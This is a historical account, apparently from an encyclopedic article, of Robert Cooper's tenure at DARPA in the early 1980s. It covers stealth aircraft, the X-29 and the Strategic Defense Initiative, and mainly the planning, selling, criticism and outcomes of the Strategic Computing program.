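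Lockheed flew a small stealth test aircraft in 1977. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown publicly acknowledged the program in August 1980, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue*. The first F-117 stealth fighter flew the month Cooper returned to the Pentagon. Cooper took credit only for "heavy investments" in moving more advanced stealth technology into planned weapons. He named no aircraft, but he may have meant Tacit Blue, which DARPA and the Air Force tested from 1982 to 1985. Its curved surfaces influenced the B-2 bomber.

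The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* describes the F-117 and the B-2 as part of the American force by the mid-1990s, when Perry was Secretary of Defense. Both aircraft were expensive. While the B-2 was still secret, *What You Don't See Is What You Get* put the cost of the B-2 program at $35 billion or, according to the program's opponents, $80 billion.

The X-29 was an experimental jet whose wings swept forward instead of back. On such wings, air flows inward toward the body, so the tips keep producing lift when the nose points steeply upward. But lift bends the tips up and twists their front edges upward, which increases the lift and twists them further, until the wing may break. Metal wings stiff enough to resist this would have been too heavy. Grumman, the manufacturer, angled the carbon fibers in the wing so that it resisted twisting as it bent. The aircraft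 was also unstable, so computers had to adjust its controls about 40 times a second.

DARPA had begun studying forward-swept wings in the 1970s. Grumman won the contract to build the X-29 in December 1981, and the first one flew three years later. Several hundred flights by two X-29s showed that the wings were safe and that a pilot could keep control at very high angles of attack. The wings didn't reduce drag as much as the designers had hoped, and no American service bought a fighter that used them. The X-29 worked well as a test of materials and controls, but it didn't lead to the kind of technology transfer to the armed forces that Cooper wanted.

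### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983, Reagan announced a research effort to defend the country against nuclear missiles. Lynn told DARPA that the speech "caught us all with our pants down". He guessed that perhaps three quarters of the people who understood the technical issues thought the plan impractical.

Cooper took part in the discussions that followed, and he claimed to have named the program the Strategic Defense Initiative. Roland and Shiman report this as his claim in one chapter and as a fact in the next. The claim is plausible, since he gave Strategic Computing its similar name in the same period. The Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), a study from DeLauer's office, shows that the name was official by April 1984, but not who thought of it.

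Cooper may have named the program, but he didn't believe in it. Roland and Shiman write that he and DeLauer both opposed it, fearing that it would fail and take money from better research. Cooper told Roland and Shiman that the technologies "were not going to be successful in my lifetime". He defended the program in public, including in a testy Senate hearing about whether computers would have to decide when to fire. He described his doubts years later, when they were easier to admit, but Lynn's memories support his account.

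The White House sensed this opposition within the Pentagon and gave the program its own office. The office took over existing missile defense research from across the government, worth about $1.6 billion, and received another $400 million in new money. DARPA gave up three closely related projects:

- Alpha was a powerful chemical laser.
- LODE was the large mirror that would focus the beam.
- Talon Gold was the system for aiming it. To stay within a meter of its target at 1,000 kilometers, a beam can't drift by more than about a millionth of a radian, or 0.00006 degrees.

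According to Lynn, lasers and other beam weapons had been taking about a quarter of DARPA's budget, and the whole office responsible for them left DARPA, along with some space projects. Cooper said that he had moved as many of these technologies as he could and "got rid of them".

Lynn thought DARPA was probably better off, because spending on beam weapons had begun to get out of control. He said the projects that stayed at DARPA lost no money. Alpha fired on the ground in 1989, but none of the three systems flew in space.

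Cooper left DARPA in July 1985, at the end of the four years he had agreed to.

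## Planning and selling Strategic Computing

By Cooper's account, DARPA's budget for basic research had stood at about $100 million for years when he took over, and inflation was reducing what it could buy. The Pentagon asked for a large increase in two successive budgets, and Congress refused both times. Cooper lobbied against the second refusal in the autumn of 1981. He told Norberg that computer companies were part of the problem, because IBM, Cray Research and others did not want the government influencing how computers developed.

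Robert Kahn, who had run DARPA's computing office since 1979, also wanted more money. He had co-designed the rules that the Internet's networks use to exchange data. According to Roland and Shiman, he had already won back some funding under Cooper's predecessor, so computing may have suffered less than Cooper remembered. *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985) still puts computer science at only about 10 percent of DARPA's budget historically, which would have been about $58 million in 1981.

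Cooper concluded that he could get more money only by starting a large, visible program aimed at military problems. The money would come under applied research, a separate heading in the defense budget, and he would quietly spend part of it on basic research. He thought he might take $30 million or $40 million from a $100 million program. He recalled that university researchers disliked having specific objectives but agreed once they understood that it meant more money.

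### The first two drafts

Cooper and Kahn spent months visiting universities and companies. The universities were enthusiastic, but Cooper said the companies "had no vision". This was unfair, because in 1982 forty American firms founded a cooperative to pay for university research on semiconductors, and others were organizing a joint research company for computers and microelectronics. Roland and Shiman think the firms were more likely wary of working with the government and of breaking antitrust law.

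In his first draft, of September 1982, Kahn proposed spending $648–730 million over six years on microchips, new computer designs and artificial intelligence. He listed sixteen abilities that the research might give computers, such as understanding speech and interpreting images, and called them "generic applications". Roland and Shiman suspect that Kahn was using Cooper's vocabulary to describe research he already wanted to do. Kahn left most of the military products to a later program.

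Members of Congress and their aides had told Cooper privately that they liked the idea but needed a clear, forceful proposal. Kahn's second draft, in May 1983, partly met that need. It described a ten-year program in two phases and requested $689 million for the first, including $130.5 million, or 19 percent, for three applications: an assistant for pilots, a system to help commanders manage a battle, and an unmanned submarine.

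The second draft also contained many numerical targets. Signal-processing computers, which performed 10–50 million operations a second in 1983, were to reach a billion by 1986 and a trillion by 1990. A speech system was to understand any speaker using a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office, or 500 words somewhere as noisy as a cockpit, though Kahn set no date for this.

### Kahn's case and Cooper's

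Kahn argued that nobody could say in advance what the research would produce or when. He liked to compare it to the Lewis and Clark expedition, which would have been unnecessary if its leaders could have described the country beforehand. Researchers learn from each result what to try next, so a plan that fixes the product and the date at the start commits them to an approach when they know least about it. As the date approaches, they will also tend to choose a method that can pass the demonstration over one that might work better in the long run. A general advance can have uses that nobody foresaw. DARPA had supported the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, because the technology looked good, and had trusted that military uses would follow.

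In Cooper's view, someone still had to decide how much to spend and when to stop. From a promise to improve the "technology base", Congress could not judge whether $600 million was too little or $700 million too much, and DARPA could not distinguish slow progress from failure. A military product with dated milestones provides a way to test both the budget and the progress. It also exposes problems that separate laboratories can ignore. Advice to a fighter pilot is useless if it arrives a minute late, so the speech system, reasoning program and computer must be fast enough together and fit in the aircraft. A project with a user from the beginning is also less likely to go unused, as Cooper complained that research elsewhere in the Pentagon did.

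Kahn justified the new money by saying that the technology in these fields was nearly ready, which made it awkward for him to refuse to say what it would produce. But if it was not nearly ready, Cooper's products were premature.

Cooper used DARPA's budget to pay for a study by a Defense Science Board panel. Two of the panel's members doubted that artificial intelligence was ready. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems they could not yet solve. He recommended powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. Robert Everett, who had helped build the country's computerized air defense system, thought the armed services needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed faster computers. Their objections came too late to matter, since the panel reported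 in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the program.

### Conway's rewrite

Cooper still did not think he could sell Kahn's plan. While Kahn was in the hospital for elective surgery in 1983, Cooper asked Lynn Conway to rewrite it. Conway had just come to DARPA from Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. With Carver Mead, she had written the standard textbook on designing chips with very large numbers of transistors, and she had organized a system that let students send in designs electronically and get finished chips back within weeks.

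Conway took a small team to the offices of BDM, a Virginia contractor that was preparing a bid to provide support services to the same program. Their version of the plan reversed the order of Kahn's reasoning. He had expected better chips to lead to better computers, then to more capable software, and eventually to military uses. In the new plan, the military uses determined what the software had to do, and the software determined what computers and chips DARPA needed. The team also cut the list of artificial intelligence topics to four: vision, speech, natural language and expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgment with hand-written if-then rules.

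Kahn found the result "punchy" and "inflammatory". Cooper also wanted timetables, and Kahn agreed to supply them if nobody's name appeared on the plan. He got them by asking experts around the country where their fields might be in five or ten years with enough money. Many of the milestones were therefore forecasts by people who stood to receive the funds, and DARPA had asked these people to be ambitious.

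| Draft | Proposed cost | Military applications |
|---|---|---|
| September 1982 | $648–730 million over six years | Mostly left to a later program |
| May 1983 | $689 million for the first phase | Pilot's assistant, battle management, unmanned submarine |
| 28 October 1983 | About $600 million for the first phase | Pilot's Associate, battle management, driverless land vehicle |

The land vehicle replaced the submarine, which gave each service a project it would want. According to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, the vehicle was for the Army, the Pilot's Associate for the Air Force and battle management for the Navy.

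The plan had a problem that neither Kahn nor Conway solved. The engineers building the vehicle had to start designing it before researchers had developed the chips and programs it needed. Roland and Shiman point out that if the engineers could count on the research arriving on schedule, it was not very daring. If they used existing parts instead, they were doing ordinary engineering, and the new research had no product to go into.

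### Japan and Congress

Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason, in October 1981. Physics Today's *Supercomputers* put its cost at $500 million. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to take over artificial intelligence, and Feigenbaum repeated the warning to Congress.

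Cooper and Kahn visited the Japanese project and came home unworried, because they thought Japan was well behind and had chosen the wrong technical approach. Cooper nevertheless encouraged Congress to fear it. He later told Roland and Shiman that he had used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members, and even that he had gone to Japan to collect material for the argument. His private judgment held up, since the project ended in 1992 without producing the machines it had promised.

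The effort to sell Strategic Computing worked very well. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to Japan and recommended giving the agency substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. In August, according to Physics Today, Cooper told a conference at Los Alamos that DARPA would put at least $500 million into advanced computing over five years. His boss, Richard DeLauer, interjected that the field probably needed $3 billion. The White House science adviser, George Keyworth, meanwhile told Congress that the country could keep its lead without a "crash" program. Reagan signed the bill that funded Strategic Computing on 8 December 1983.

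### How seriously Cooper took the applications

Cooper's account to Norberg makes the applications sound like a cover. He remembered telling researchers that, with so much money in the program, he could "skim off" what basic research needed and "no one will see it". Congress had twice refused that money, so by his own account he was getting around its decision.

However, Cooper did more than sell the program. He and DeLauer agreed to try to get the Pilot's Associate into the F-22, a planned fighter whose single pilot would have to monitor many sensors at supersonic speed. He required any proposal for a new computer to come jointly from a university and a company, so that the company could manufacture the machine if it worked, though neither side liked this. According to the Good Science Project's history, *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, he used the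 applications both to persuade politicians and to steer the computing office's research in a coherent direction.

Cooper had also been pressing for demonstrations and industrial contracts across the whole agency, including in fields where he had no such budget problem to hide. He probably both believed in the applications and found them convenient. He meant to divert 30 or 40 percent of the money, which left most of it for the program's stated purpose. He may have exaggerated the trick in 1993, when talking to a historian who had just suggested that DARPA had neglected universities.

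### What the land vehicle required

The plan of October 1983 called for an unmanned vehicle that could travel 50 kilometers cross-country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, inspect a target and report back. The planners estimated that it would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules a second. A rule might tell the vehicle to steer left if there was a ditch ahead and the ground to the left was clear. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50–100 rules a second, so the vehicle needed one that was 70 to 140 times as fast.

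A vehicle traveling at 60 kilometers an hour covers almost 17 meters a second, so at 7,000 rules a second it could apply about 420 rules per meter. To do the same amount of reasoning per meter, a 1983 system would have had to drive at less than one kilometer an hour. The 50-kilometer trip would have taken two and a half to five days instead of 50 minutes.

Better chips would supply much of the increase in computing speed. If speed doubled every two years, as transistor counts did, it would increase 32-fold in a decade. Parallel computers or better programs would have to make computing another two to four times faster, which was plausible.

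Vision was a much bigger problem. The planners wanted 10–100 billion instructions a second for it, roughly 250 to 3,300 times the 30–40 million that existing machines managed. The computer also had to weigh less than 500 pounds and use less than a kilowatt. Even a fast enough computer would be no help unless someone knew how to write a program that could recognize a ditch, since rules about ditches were useless if the vision system mistook a ditch for a shadow.

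### Computers and the decision to fire

Some computer scientists objected to the program's purpose. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of an electronic discussion group at Xerox's Palo Alto center, whose members worried about computers and nuclear war. It became a formal organization in March 1983. Computers and People (1985) published an assessment of the plan by three of the organization's members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman.

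Critics in the group called Strategic Computing's products "killer robots". The land vehicle was officially for reconnaissance, but a machine that can drive itself to a target can also carry a gun. The critics asked who would program it to recognize friendly troops or children. They also argued that artificial intelligence was unreliable. Large programs contain errors that appear only in situations the programmers did not foresee, and war produces many such situations. In a system that controlled nuclear weapons, such an error could start a war.

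A possible answer was that faster computers would give commanders better information and leave the decisions to them. This fairly described much of the battle management plan. It was less convincing for missile defense, which the October plan named among the tasks that would need automation, because the computer might have to act before anyone could consider its advice. Jonathan Jacky, who wrote against the program at the time, calls the official replies "blustering" in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* and accuses the computer scientists who defended the program of evasion.

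Cooper was the group's main target, partly because of his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on Reagan's missile defense program. The plan was to destroy Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning, a period of only a few minutes. In Roland and Shiman's account, Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked how long the United States would have to decide whether to fire, and whether anyone could realistically reach the president in that time. Cooper said the question was hypothetical. When they persisted, he called Tsongas's argument spurious and suggested that Biden was making the hearing a "carnival". Biden answered that he did not want the program "in the hands of a man like you".

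Cooper was right that nobody had designed the system yet, but the missiles would leave only a few minutes to respond, and no later design could lengthen that time very much. If the defense had to fire within those minutes, the president would probably have to authorize it in advance and let a computer judge whether an attack had begun. The senators were asking whether the administration accepted this, and Cooper could have answered without knowing the details of the weapons. He also had private doubts about missile defense, which probably made the hearing harder for him.

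The protests did Strategic Computing little harm. According to Roland and Shiman, the protests even improved its standing in the Pentagon, where officers liked the idea of robot weapons. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, required that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but did not require a person to approve every shot.

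### What the program produced

Kahn and Conway spent the first half of 1984 competing for control of the program. Kahn remembered Cooper calling this "creative tension". In July Cooper moved the program into his own office, with Kahn in charge of its technical development. All three left DARPA in 1985, leaving others to carry out the plan.

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the land vehicle, an eight-wheeled box the size of a small truck. In May 1985 it followed a paved road near Denver for about a kilometer at 3 kilometers an hour. It later covered 4.5 kilometers at up to 10 kilometers an hour, and reached about 20 in tests. Shadows and changing light confused its vision system, and a program that found the edge of the road one day could miss it the next. In 1987 researchers from Hughes got it to cross several hundred meters of rough ground at about 3 kilometers an hour, a twentieth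 of the speed in the plan. No vehicle had navigated such terrain by itself before, but the result was of no use to the Army. DARPA wound the project down the next year.

The Pilot's Associate got as far as a flight simulator, where Lockheed's version could assess threats and suggest plans to the pilot. It never flew in a fighter, and the F-22 went into service without it. The battle management project came closest to regular use, providing planning software for the Navy's Pacific Fleet. A related DARPA tool called DART helped the military schedule the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War of 1991.

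The program also paid for parallel computers, which Cooper had favored since his experience with one at Goddard. The best known was the Connection Machine, with up to 65,536 simple processors. The company that made it went bankrupt in 1994, but nearly all supercomputers since then have used many processors working together.

The budget came under pressure soon after Cooper left. In December 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which forced cuts in the federal deficit, ended Reagan's military buildup and disrupted Strategic Computing. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, had a low opinion of expert systems and cut funding for artificial intelligence. By the early 1990s much of the remaining work had moved into a federal program for high-performance computing. DARPA had spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing in ten years.

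Roland and Shiman trace much of the trouble to the dispute between Kahn and Cooper, and judge that including both men's ideas of how technology advances gave the plan a "cognitive dissonance" that would "preclude successful execution of the program". That may give too much weight to the dispute, since the land vehicle would have mistaken shadows for the edge of the road even if the two men had agreed. Roland and Shiman also think Kahn missed the importance of the personal computer, whose makers went on to spend far more on research than DARPA did. In *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (2020), Emma Salisbury asks whether small steps toward machine intelligence are worth billions of dollars of public money.

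Cooper told Norberg, "I don't think that money was wasted." He had set two tests for the program. The first was whether it would train more computer scientists with doctorates, at more universities, and he thought it had, because he kept meeting them. His best example was a Stanford graduate who had built an expert system at Lockheed to control spacecraft and then founded a company to sell the software. Cooper was on the company's board. Some of these people would have earned their degrees without the program, and Cooper gave no figures. The second test was whether the new technology got into military systems, and he said that was still undecided.

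Engineers have since met several of the 1983 targets. In December 1996 a computer with more than 7,000 processors at Sandia National Laboratories reached a trillion arithmetic operations a second, six years after the date Kahn had set for signal processors, though it filled a large room. In 2005 a driverless car from Stanford won a 212-kilometer DARPA race through the Nevada desert at an average of about 31 kilometers an hour. Its task was easier than that of the vehicle in the plan, because it followed desert tracks along a route the organizers had marked with satellite coordinates. Its software learned to recognize drivable ground by comparing camera images with laser measurements, so nobody had to write rules for every kind of terrain. Phones now use neural networks trained on recordings to transcribe speech from new speakers, with vocabularies far larger than 10,000 words.
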